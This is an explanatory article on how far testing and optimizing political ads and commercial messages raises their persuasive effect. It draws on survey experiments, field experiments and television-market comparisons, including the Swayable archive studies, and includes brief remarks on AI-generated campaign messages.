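# How much testing and optimizing messages improves political and advertising persuasion

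## What it means to test and optimize a message

Message testing means showing different versions of an advertisement, letter or speech to randomly chosen groups of people and comparing their responses. Political campaigns, charities and companies do it to decide which version to run. Message optimization is the broader effort to get more persuasion from the same budget, through such tests or other tools. Suppose a Senate campaign has ten draft television advertisements and money to air one. It can let its consultants pick, or it can spend part of the budget on a test and air the draft that performs best. The question is how much better off the campaign is if it tests.

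That depends on how much an ordinary advertisement persuades voters, how far the ten drafts differ, how well a test can tell them apart, and how much of the winning draft's advantage remains when voters see it at home. These quantities also bear on the more general worry that enough searching, by people or by AI systems, will find arguments that are convincing whether or not they are true.

### How a test measures an effect

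To measure what an advertisement does, a test randomly assigns each participant either to see one of the ads or to join a control group that sees none of them, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. Asking an ad's viewers how they will vote isn't enough, because they may have differed from everyone else before they saw it. Many tests give the control group a placebo, an unrelated message of the same length, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the ad's content. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests that the company Swayable ran for Democratic campaigns, in which the placebo was a public service video on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving.

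Effects are usually measured in percentage points (pp). If 50% of the control group and 51% of the viewers intend to vote for the candidate, the effect is 1 pp. Swayable's surveys asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for someone, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100, so a rise in the average from 50 to 51 also counts as 1 pp. But that rise could come from one viewer in a hundred switching sides, or from many viewers warming slightly to the candidate without anyone switching. Somewhat reassuringly, Hewitt and colleagues got similar estimates when they recoded the ratings into for, against and undecided.

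A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread around its average. Five ads with effects of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 pp have an average effect of 1 pp and a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. Individual voters' answers vary far more. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, each answer counts as 0 or 100, so every answer is 50 points from the average and the standard deviation is 50 pp.

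This is why tests need so many people. Sampling error is the gap between a test's result and the truth that arises from who happened to land in which group. Its typical size, the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For one group of 500, that is 50/√500, or about 2.2 pp. For the difference between an ad group and a control group of 500 each, it is 50 × √(2/500), or about 3.2 pp. In a test of that size, an ad with a true effect of 1 pp can easily come out at −2 or +4 pp. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 pp would take 20,000 people per group. Swayable's tests averaged between 348 and 717 people per ad, depending on the election. For the 2020 tests, Hewitt and colleagues were able to make the estimates more precise by adjusting for party, age and other information respondents gave before watching, which removes some of the variation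 unrelated to the ad.

Now suppose the campaign's ten drafts are all equally good. If the campaign tests each on 500 people with a yes-or-no question, the top scorer will still be about 3.4 pp above the mean of the ten on average, purely by chance. To find out how much messages really differ, a researcher has to subtract the variance due to sampling error (its standard deviation squared) from the variance of the measured effects. If the measured effects of many ads have a standard deviation of 2.5 pp, and sampling error alone would produce 2.24 pp, then the true effects have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2.24²), or about 1.1 pp. That corrected standard deviation is the spread, written τ.

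### Opinions, votes, sales and clicks

In a survey experiment, respondents are randomly assigned to see a message or a control and then answer questions about their views. These experiments are fast and fairly cheap. Swayable describes a 2024 test of a Kamala Harris advertisement that took 24 hours and included 3,043 respondents. If the company split them evenly between ad and control and asked a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 1.8 percentage points, and larger for any single state or party. The method measures stated opinion right after exposure, among people who agreed to take a survey.

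Random assignment also keeps the comparison fair only if people stay in the survey. If an irritating ad makes a candidate's opponents quit, the remaining viewers will look persuaded. Swayable's engineers could reconstruct who had started and then quit for 22 of the studies from 2020. About 4% of people quit, and the ad they saw had a statistically significant effect on whether they finished in only one study.

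A field experiment tests a message where it is used. The researcher randomizes which households get the leaflet, the canvasser or the commercial, then counts votes or purchases, or surveys both groups later. This comes much closer to what a campaign wants to know. But because the ballot is secret, public records show whether a person voted but not for whom, so experiments on persuasion usually rely on later surveys. Field experiments on television are also very expensive. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a 2018 review of the field included only one published field experiment on candidate television ads, which was too small to compare one ad with another. Campaigns that want to rank their commercials have therefore turned to surveys.

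An A/B test, broadly defined, is a randomized comparison of how people respond to two or more versions of a message. On a website or advertising platform, software shows version A to some visitors and version B to others and logs what they click, sign or buy. These tests measure real behaviour, and the samples can be huge. But a click is usually a proxy outcome, an easily measured response that stands in for the vote, sale or belief that matters, and the people who click on a headline may already have agreed with it. Often there is also no control group that sees no message, so the test can show that B beat A but not that either version was better than nothing.

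### Better than silence, better than an ordinary message

People often confuse the effect of a message compared with no message and the effect of an optimized message compared with an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary ad raises support from 50% to 51%, and the ad that wins a test raises it to 51.5%. The winning ad's effect is 1.5 percentage points compared with no ad, but 0.5 points compared with the ad the campaign would have aired anyway. A testing company could truthfully advertise a 50% lift (a relative improvement), even though testing won over one extra viewer in 200.

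David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, says in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (2024) that ads developed with these methods can "easily double the effectiveness" of a campaign's advertising spending. This claim is about a ratio, so it would hold whether testing raised an ad's effect from 1 to 2 percentage points or from 0.1 to 0.2.

The average effect, μ, is the effect of sending a message rather than none, averaged over a set of messages. The gain from choosing among them depends on τ, the spread of their effects. If τ is zero, all ten drafts work equally well and testing them gains nothing, however effective advertising is on average. Testing is very valuable when τ is large, even if μ is zero and the typical ad is a waste of money.

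A test may rank ads correctly but misstate the effect of each one. In 2018, some of Swayable's surveys offered "no opinion" as an answer, and people in the placebo group chose it more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidates. Hewitt and colleagues excluded those answers. They argue that this shifts every ad's estimated effect within a study by about the same amount, without changing the differences between ads.

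The return on testing is the winning message's advantage over an untested one, minus the cost of the test. For a typical competitive Senate race, Hewitt and colleagues assume that an ad costs $15,000 to produce, each test subject costs $2.50, and each net vote takes $200 of advertising. At those prices, testing ten finished drafts on 500 people each, with a control group of 500, costs $13,750, enough advertising to gain about 69 net votes. Most of the expense is producing the nine extra drafts, which costs $135,000, or 675 net votes.

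### Four ways to optimize

The simplest way to optimize a message is to select among drafts. With best-of-k selection, a campaign tests k messages and runs the one with the highest measured effect. The gain is the winner's true effect minus that of an average draft. This is smaller than the difference measured in the test, because some of the winner's lead is luck.

A campaign can also match messages to people. Microtargeting shows people different messages based on data about them, so a nurse might see the health ad and a commuter the one about roads. Personalization goes further and writes or alters a message for a single recipient. A fair comparison sets tailored messages against the best single message sent to everybody, because a campaign that can afford the data could have run tests to find that message instead.

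On social media and search engines, the platform makes many of the choices. An advertiser supplies the ad and a goal, such as purchases, and the delivery algorithm decides which users see it, so the audience changes while the message stays the same. Because the algorithm looks for likely buyers, it may find people who were going to buy anyway. Advertisers can detect this only by comparing against a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the ad.

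The newest way to optimize messages is to generate them with AI or to train an AI model to persuade. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can write hundreds of drafts and answer an individual voter's objections in conversation. Developers can then make the model more persuasive through post-training, which is further training after the initial round. Researchers have to compare the model before and after post-training to measure what the training added, and compare its output with a competent person's writing to measure the benefit of using AI.

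Campaigns are already using AI without waiting for those comparisons. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting in the American midterms, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated ads in the same elections, more than 90% of it supporting Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many of those candidates lost, and the strategists NHPR quotes doubt that the ads swayed voters. They may be right, but their opinion isn't based on a comparison with a control group, and a candidate who lost with the ads might have lost by more without them.

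### From mail order to routine campaign testing

Mail-order sellers were the first advertisers to measure responses closely, because each order came with evidence of what had prompted it. Claude Hopkins's *Scientific Advertising* (1923) described "keyed" ads, whose coupons let the seller trace each reply to a particular ad. For one five-dollar article, replies to the first ad cost 85 cents each. A second writer's ad, which its author thought was better, brought replies at $14.20 each, and a third averaged 41 cents per reply over two years. If the seller received 250,000 replies a year, as Hopkins supposed, switching from the first ad to the third would save $110,000 annually. Hopkins told advertisers to judge ads by cost per customer rather than cost per reply, since an ad can draw many replies from people who never buy.

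Hopkins's book describes best-of-k selection almost in its modern form. Before a magazine mailed five million letters, it might try twenty-five versions on a thousand prospects each and then send the one that paid best. Averages found on a small scale are less reliable than Hopkins believed when he wrote that they "always hold". A letter with a true response rate of 20 per thousand will often get anywhere from 16 to 24 replies in such a test, and the luckiest of twenty-five equally good letters would get about 29. Hopkins was also an advertising man promoting his trade, so he had no reason to dwell on tests that produced nothing useful.

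Hopkins compared ads with other ads and towns with other towns, but his account does not include random assignment. Jamison (2019), in *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences*, finds that agricultural science, clinical medicine, educational psychology and social policy all adopted it within a few years of one another in the 1920s. Advertising research turned partly to proxies for sales instead. In 1933 Daniel Starch began selling surveys that asked magazine readers which ads they had noticed and read, and later in the decade George Gallup turned to measuring what people could recall, as *The History of Copytesting* recounts.

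The older approach survived in the split-run test, which the adman David Ogilvy preferred to interviews and credited to Richard Stanton. Half of a newspaper's circulation carries one headline and half another, each ad offers a free sample, and the headline that draws more requests wins. Ogilvy noted that the test could compare only two headlines at a time. In the 1980s and early 1990s, split-cable systems brought randomization to television. They could send different advertising to different households in the same town and track each household's purchases through store scanners. The best-known analysis covered roughly 389 such tests, according to *Case Studies in Advertising*. In the design it describes, the advertiser raised the amount of advertising for one group and held it fixed for the other, so the results bear more on the effect of advertising compared with none than on the choice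 between messages.

In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Gerber and Green (2000), *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, randomized nonpartisan appeals to vote among about 30,000 registered voters and found that canvassing in person raised turnout substantially. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, a later overview, dates the modern tradition of field experiments in political science from this work. However, the experiment measured turnout, and getting supporters to vote is different from changing people's minds.

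Campaigns took longer to start testing persuasive ads systematically. They usually showed a draft to a focus group of 10 or 15 people and then relied on instinct. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign tested versions of its web pages, but routine testing of commercials came about a decade later. In 2018 Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups. In 2022 it tested ads in 20 of 36, and in all four toss-up Senate races. These figures are minimums for the share of races with tested ads, because Hewitt and colleagues had no data on Swayable's competitors. In 2024 Future Forward, the largest super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), tested thousands of messages, posts and ads and approved only those that did well. Political Wire (2024), quoting the New York Times, reports that in the closing weeks the group was spending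 more on television than the Trump and Harris campaigns combined.

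## How much the average advertisement changes votes, opinions and sales

How much a 50% lift matters depends on the effect of an ordinary ad. Estimates of that effect for a single viewing range from about 2 voters in 100 to about 5 in 100,000. Most of that gap comes from when and where researchers measure. The high figures come from surveys taken as soon as the ad ends, and the low ones from vote counts in real elections.

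### Straight after watching

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) describes a survey experiment that was run in much the same form in 29 different weeks of the 2016 American presidential race. The polling company YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 respondents a week, about 34,000 in all. The researchers used ad-purchase data and news coverage to pick 49 prominent ads as the campaign went on. They randomly assigned each respondent to watch one of that week's ads, a placebo ad for car insurance or, in some weeks, two political ads. Respondents then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote.

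The average ad moved ratings of its target by 0.049 points in the direction the sponsor wanted, about 1.2% of the scale's range. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be slightly below zero or as high as 2 percentage points.

The Swayable archive covers 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the 2020 presidential ads had an average effect of 0.85 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.00. Ads for lower offices had larger average effects, at 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018. The 2018 figure is the least certain because of that year's "no opinion" answers. Swayable's clients were all Democratic, so we can't tell from the archive whether Republican ads work equally well.

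### Close to election day

Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about whether campaigns have only "minimal effects" on how people vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that they do. They combined 40 field experiments and close substitutes on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman put this at one persuaded voter in about 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading, and conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

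That average depends heavily on one experiment. Weighting each of the 29 estimates by its precision reproduces the 0.13, but about 72% of the weight goes to a single mail experiment from a 2004 paper by Alan Gerber, which found an effect of 0.01 pp. The other 28 estimates average about 0.4 pp, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. Only two of the 29 concern television, and neither is precise enough to rule out an effect of one percentage point. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that evidence on television and online ads is scarce, so the conclusion that the average effect is zero is much firmer for leaflets than for commercials.

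Their own studies provided precise evidence on personal contact, which had been lacking. They worked with Working America, a canvassing organisation tied to the AFL-CIO labour federation. The group recruited voters into an online survey on many subjects, then sent canvassers to deliver either a persuasive script or a placebo. Only people who answered the door got the follow-up survey, which limited the comparison to voters the canvassers had met. In the experiments with outcomes measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of 1 point. The same organisation had moved support by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so the 2016 result wasn't simply due to bad canvassing.

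Primaries and ballot measures do seem to be different. Across the existing experiments, the average effect was 3.2 pp for ballot measures (interval 1.4 to 5.0) and 4.5 pp for primaries (interval −1.4 to 10.4). The ballot measure estimate is fairly solid, but the interval for primaries includes zero, which doesn't support Kalla and Broockman's description of the effects there as clearly significant. They argue that voters in these contests have no party label to show them which side they are on, so a leaflet or a conversation can influence them more.

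Timing also matters. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, persuaded Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize where and when its early television ads ran. Support for Perry rose by about 5 pp, and within a week the gain had vanished. Kalla and Broockman set this beside three other campaigns in which researchers varied the timing of the contact or of the survey. The effects, in percentage points, were:

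| Campaign | Early contact, early survey | Early contact, later survey | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Early persuasion faded, and the campaigns that tried again near the election had no clear effect, even immediately. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard what they want to hear and settled on their party's candidate.

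The survey experiments fit this account only partly. When Coppock and colleagues showed the same ad in different weeks of 2016, it worked about equally well each time. In the Swayable tests, effects on how much people liked a candidate shrank as the election approached, but effects on vote choice did not clearly shrink. An ad can apparently still change survey answers in October if people have to watch it and respond straight away.

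### Could the average hide large effects?

An average effect of 0.7 percentage points could come from an ad that persuades almost nobody, or from one that wins over 10% of viewers and drives away 9.3%. If the second case were common, campaigns could gain a lot by showing each ad only to the viewers it wins over.

Coppock and colleagues designed their experiments to test whether effects differ across viewers and ads. They found little sign of a backlash among viewers from the opposing party. Ads that favoured Democrats moved Democratic viewers' ratings by 0.106 points in the intended direction and Republican viewers' ratings by 0.039, although the Republican figure could easily be zero. Ads that favoured Republicans moved Republicans' ratings by 0.048 points in the intended direction and Democrats' ratings by 0.026 points in the opposite direction, but neither figure is distinguishable from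 zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups about as well as ads from candidates. Residents of battleground states responded much like everyone else.

These comparisons rule out large opposing effects between the groups they measured, but not modest ones. The researchers didn't measure personality or interest in politics, which other theories of persuasion emphasise. The estimates for votes are less precise than those for ratings. The estimated spread of true effects on vote choice is 2 percentage points, which would mean that about a third of the ads backfired, but the data are almost as consistent with every ad having the same effect.

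Selective publication may partly explain why so many researchers have reported that persuasion works only on certain people or with certain messages. The weekly estimates varied a good deal, as one would expect with samples of this size. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, readers would have seen one large success and three failures, and could have invented a theory for each. *Errata*, a later list of eight corrections to the published article, lowers the success, the largest positive result, from more than 0.5 rating points to 0.43. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

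Some field experiments have found that the same message moves different groups in opposite directions. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Support for his Democratic opponent appeared to rise among Black voters and fall among white voters, so the group took many white voters off its lists. In a summary for campaigns, *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* (2017), Kalla and Broockman credit targeting guided by experiments with an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their longer paper, where the four estimates for the retargeted canvassing average 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1. The four estimates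 also come from tracking contacted and uncontacted voters over time, which is weaker evidence than random assignment.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, studied an eight-month, $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states. Average turnout didn't change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model classed as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues more generally that research on digital platforms relies too much on averages and misses effects on targeted groups.

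The average effect in the Aggarwal study obscures a small difference between Biden and Trump leaners. If a million people of each leaning had seen the ads, Biden would have gained about 4,000 votes and Trump would have lost about 3,000. At a cost of $8.9 million, that is more than $1,200 for each vote added to Biden's margin.

### Do rival campaigns cancel each other out?

Another reply to the sceptics is that effective ads on both sides can cancel each other out. If each party's ads win 2% of voters from the other, the polls won't move and an observer will wrongly conclude that ads do nothing. Critics often made this point about the early research on minimal effects, which followed ordinary campaigns without running randomized experiments.

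Kalla and Broockman point out that the criticism doesn't apply to randomized experiments. The opposing campaign doesn't know which households are in the treatment group, so its leaflets and commercials reach the treatment and control groups alike, and the difference between the groups still measures the effect of one side's message.

Even randomized experiments could miss persuasion if the first leaflet changes people's minds and the experiments keep measuring the effect of the hundredth. Kalla and Broockman answer that most voters in their canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit, and that hard-fought primaries still show effects. The first point is only partly convincing, because voters who had no other visit may still have seen hundreds of commercials. Coppock and colleagues' experiments offer better evidence, because one more ad moved battleground voters about as much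 as voters elsewhere, even though battleground voters were seeing far more advertising.

Cancellation is a more serious problem for experiments that remove both sides' ads at once. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to remove political ads for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on turnout, feelings about the candidates, political knowledge or polarization.

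The Democratic and Republican ads probably did not offset each other, because most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters. A Democrat in the experiment therefore mainly lost Democratic ads, and there was no effect among Democrats or Republicans separately. A simpler explanation is that ads shown to people who already agree, often to ask them for money, don't change many minds. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided the problem of offsetting ads by randomizing a set of digital ads across precincts and comparing the Democratic share of the vote. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effect was small and fairly precise.

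### Television and the price of a vote

There are too few field experiments on television ads to estimate their effect on votes, so the best figures come from election results. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) combines records of ad airings with county results for more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. It estimates how much a candidate's vote share rises when the candidate airs 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months of the race.

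Correlating ads with votes greatly overstates the ads' effect, because campaigns may advertise most where they expect to do well. For presidential races, a crude correlation links 100 extra airings to a gain of 0.158 percentage points. The researchers' strictest method compares neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% in 2012, but one is in the Pittsburgh market and the other is in the Johnstown-Altoona market. Differences in how such neighbours' votes change between elections are much more likely to come from the ads. This method puts the effect at 0.018 points, about a ninth of the crude figure. The researchers also checked whether the next election's ads predict this election's votes, which would suggest a hidden cause, and found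 that they don't.

Effects are larger for less prominent offices. A 100-ad advantage is worth 0.038 pp in Senate races, 0.055 pp in races for governor and 0.35 pp in races for state treasurer. This is probably because voters know less about these candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of respondents couldn't say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates.

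Dividing the cost of the airings by the votes gained gives $365 per vote in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Hewitt and colleagues use the Senate figure to work out whether testing pays, but it is rough. Statistical uncertainty in the ad effect alone gives a range of about $150 to $310. Using all counties instead of only neighbouring pairs raises the estimated effect and lowers the cost per vote to about $140. Presidential estimates vary as well. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) used a similar border method for the elections of 2004 to 2012, and their estimates imply about $170 per vote at 2008 prices.

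The two teams also disagree about how the ads work. Spenkuch and Toniatti conclude that advertising mainly changes which party's supporters turn out. Sides and colleagues argue that ads mostly change people's minds. They find no link between ads and partisan turnout when they compare neighbouring counties. They also find that ads for one office don't help the party's candidates for other offices, as they would if they brought out more of the party's supporters. The later and much larger dataset supports their view, but the question isn't settled. If ads mainly affect turnout, testing messages by asking people whom they support would often pick the wrong ad.

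Sides and colleagues estimate that each presidential airing in 2012 was worth three or four gross rating points, a measure of audience size in which 100 points equal one viewing per person on average. A hundred airings therefore gave each person an average of three or four viewings at home, which together moved the vote by 0.018 pp, or about 0.005 pp per viewing. The Swayable figure for a viewing in a survey, 0.85 pp, is more than a hundred times larger.

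The comparison is crude, but the gap is too large to ignore. People at home talk over commercials and have often seen the ad before, and its effect can fade before they vote. Hewitt and colleagues therefore take the $200 price from the election results and use the surveys only to judge how much better one ad is than another.

### How a tiny effect can decide an election

An effect of 0.005 pp per viewing means that about one viewing in 20,000 gains a vote, but campaigns buy tens of millions of viewings and some elections are very close. A $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes at $200 each, which Sides and colleagues say would have tipped several recent contests. In 2016, a $10 million advantage in a single state would have gained a presidential candidate about 27,000 votes, enough to change the result in Michigan, Wisconsin, New Hampshire, Nevada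 or Maine. Persuading a voter to switch sides also changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one.

According to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?*, Biden won Wisconsin by 0.7 points in 2020, so moving a little over 0.35% of the vote from him to Trump would have reversed the result. At 0.018 percentage points per 100 airings, Trump would have needed nearly 2,000 more airings relative to Biden than he actually had, in every television market in the state. Advantages of that size do occur, but they are hard to get because both sides usually buy enough airtime to match each other. Sides and colleagues don't claim that advertising often decides elections. Even a swing of six standard deviations, from an extreme Republican advertising advantage to an extreme Democratic one, would shift a presidential vote by about half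 a point and a Senate vote by about one point.

This also explains why neither campaign can safely stop advertising. If both air 5,000 ads, the net effect is close to zero, but if only one stopped, its opponent would have a 5,000-ad advantage. Sides and colleagues found little evidence that extra ads stop working, except at very high volumes.

The dispute over minimal effects is smaller than it looks. Kalla and Broockman's interval for a single contact, −0.29 to 0.55 pp, contains every effect that Sides and colleagues report for 100 airings. The two teams mostly disagree about how to describe an effect of around 0.1 pp. If a leaflet costs 50 cents to print and post and persuades one recipient in 800, each vote gained costs $400, only slightly more than a presidential vote gained through television advertising. Kalla and Broockman call that effect "substantively zero", which seems right as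 a statement about how easily elites can manipulate voters, but a campaign with money left in October might still reasonably send the leaflet.

### Sales

Advertising's effect on sales is often hard to measure, even though companies can observe purchases directly, while political campaigns can't see how individuals vote. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large field experiments on online advertising for American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical experiment couldn't distinguish a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

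An ad's effect on sales is hard to measure because purchases vary enormously from person to person, while an ad is so cheap that it needs to change very little to pay for itself. Suppose customers spend $7 on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $70, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the company keeps half of each sale as profit. To break even, the ads need to raise average spending by 28 cents. With 2 million people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 70 × √(2/2,000,000), or 7 cents. A campaign that exactly broke even would produce a 95% interval from about a 50% loss to a 50% profit on the money spent on ads. Few companies can run a test that size for every campaign.

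One way around this is to pool many brands. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television advertising for 288 packaged-goods brands, also by comparing areas on either side of television-market borders. For the typical brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by only about 0.1%, much less than earlier published research had suggested. The last dollar spent on advertising lost money for more than 80% of the brands, and advertising as a whole paid for itself for only about a third of all the brands. Shoppers already know these brands, so the results may not apply well to new products, just as the effects of presidential ads are a poor guide to the effects of ads in races for state treasurer.

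Ads can also look effective because they reach people who were about to buy anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this at eBay, which was paying search engines to place its ads above the ordinary results. When eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links. The researchers then switched off eBay's other search ads on Google in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and sales there hardly fell. Correlations between ad spending and sales had implied returns of well over 1,000%, but the return estimated from the experiment was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on each dollar spent. The ads did bring in purchases from new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought just as much without them.

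## How much messages differ, and whether anyone can predict the best one

The average presidential ad gained 0.85 percentage points in a survey. That figure helps a campaign decide whether to advertise, but not which draft to air. Testing the drafts is useful only if their true effects differ, so its value depends on the spread of those effects, τ. The 2016 experiments by Coppock and colleagues were too small to show whether τ was above zero.

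### Separating real differences from noise

Researchers estimate τ with random-effects meta-analysis, which builds on the subtraction of variances described earlier. It treats the measured effect of each ad as a sum:

measured effect = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true effect, u is the gap between this ad's true effect and μ, and e is sampling error. Across ads, u has a standard deviation of τ, while e has a standard deviation of s, the test's standard error. If u and e are independent, the measured effects have a variance of τ² + s², so the analyst estimates τ by finding the value that best fits the scatter in the results. Larger tests have a smaller s and count for more in the estimate.

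A companion calculation, the Q-test, checks whether τ could be zero. The analyst squares each ad's distance from the average, divides it by s² and adds up the results. For k equally good ads, the total should be about k − 1. Suppose researchers test 101 ads, each with a standard error of 1 point. The total will be around 100 if the ads are equally good and around 112 if τ is 0.34 points. But equally good ads would produce a total of 112 or more about one time in five by chance, so researchers couldn't settle whether a spread of that size exists even with a hundred ads tested this precisely.

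Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments from the Swayable archive, run by 51 campaigns. These tested about 140 ads from 2018, 190 from 2020 races below the presidency ("downballot" races) and 290 from the 2020 presidential race. The analysis included every video Swayable had tested in those elections that tried to win votes for a Democrat or take them from a Republican, and left out ads about issues or turnout. The researchers' contract let them publish whatever they found, so campaigns couldn't hide failures or keep successful tactics to themselves, and journals couldn't filter out dull results.

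All the ads in an experiment share one placebo group, so if that group happens to contain unusually many people hostile to the candidate, every ad will look more effective than it is. An analysis that ignored this would count one chance error several times. Hewitt and colleagues built the resulting correlation between the ads' estimated effects into their model. They also ran the method on simulated ads with identical effects, and it wrongly detected differences about 5% of the time, the rate expected at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

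These are their estimates for vote choice, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Ads | Average effect (μ) | Spread (τ) | Spread among ads in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 (1.60 to 2.94) | 1.42 (0.90 to 1.99) | 1.26 (0.75 to 1.82) |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 (0.86 to 1.51) | 0.47 (0.00 to 0.85) | 0.37 (0.00 to 0.78) |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 (0.69 to 1.00) | 0.34 (0.14 to 0.50) | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.48) |

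The last column is closest to the choice a campaign faces, since it compares ads that one client tested on the same pool of people. Its figures are only a little lower than the overall spread, so differences between candidates or samples don't explain most of the variation.

If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of the 2020 presidential ads gained between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and fewer than one in 100 backfired. For the 2018 ads, that range was −0.5 to 5.1 points, and about one in 20 backfired. The 2-point spread that Coppock and colleagues estimated for 2016 now looks much too high.

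The evidence for differences among the 2020 downballot ads is weak. The interval for τ reaches zero, and when Hewitt and colleagues compared ads only within experiments, the Q-test gave a p-value of 0.25, so equally good ads could easily have produced those results. The same ads did clearly differ in how much they improved opinions of the candidates, with a spread of 0.85 points and an interval from 0.50 to 1.20.

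### Is a typical good ad 50% better?

Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the ratio of the spread to the average effect, τ/μ, is 0.51 on average, so an ad one standard deviation above the mean is about 50% more persuasive than an average one. The absolute differences are tiny, and even the 2018 spread is only about 0.03 of the standard deviation of individual votes. But the ratio matters to a campaign that pays for millions of viewings, and Hewitt and colleagues use it to simulate how much a campaign should spend on tests.

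The ratio is a bit lower for vote choice, the outcome that matters most. The estimates in the table give 0.63 in 2018 and 0.40 in both 2020 sets, an average of 0.48. Including the ratios for opinions of the candidates raises the average to about 0.52. A campaign preparing for a presidential race would do better to use the 2020 figure and assume that a good ad is 40% more persuasive than an average one. The text of the published article gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

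The archive covers only Democratic ads, and its records of who quit the surveys are incomplete. Swayable also recruited all the respondents online. There is also a conflict of interest, because four of the eight authors have a financial stake in Swayable, which benefits if customers believe that ads differ, and Hewitt worked for the company for part of 2020. However, the team registered its analysis plans in advance, someone outside the team checked the analysis, and the data are public. The team also had to use the complete archive, so it had little room to pick flattering results.

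### The search for a recipe

A campaign wouldn't need tests if it could tell which drafts were best by looking at them. Political scientists and consultants have many theories about this and disagree on questions such as whether attacks work better than praise, whether ordinary people make better messengers than politicians, and whether an ad should make viewers angry or give them facts.

Hewitt and colleagues collected these ideas from published research and from Swayable's conversations with its clients. They had undergraduates watch the ads and rate their features, with three students rating each 2018 ad and two rating each 2020 ad. The researchers checked whether ads with a given feature had larger effects, and whether that held in every set of elections where they had measured the feature.

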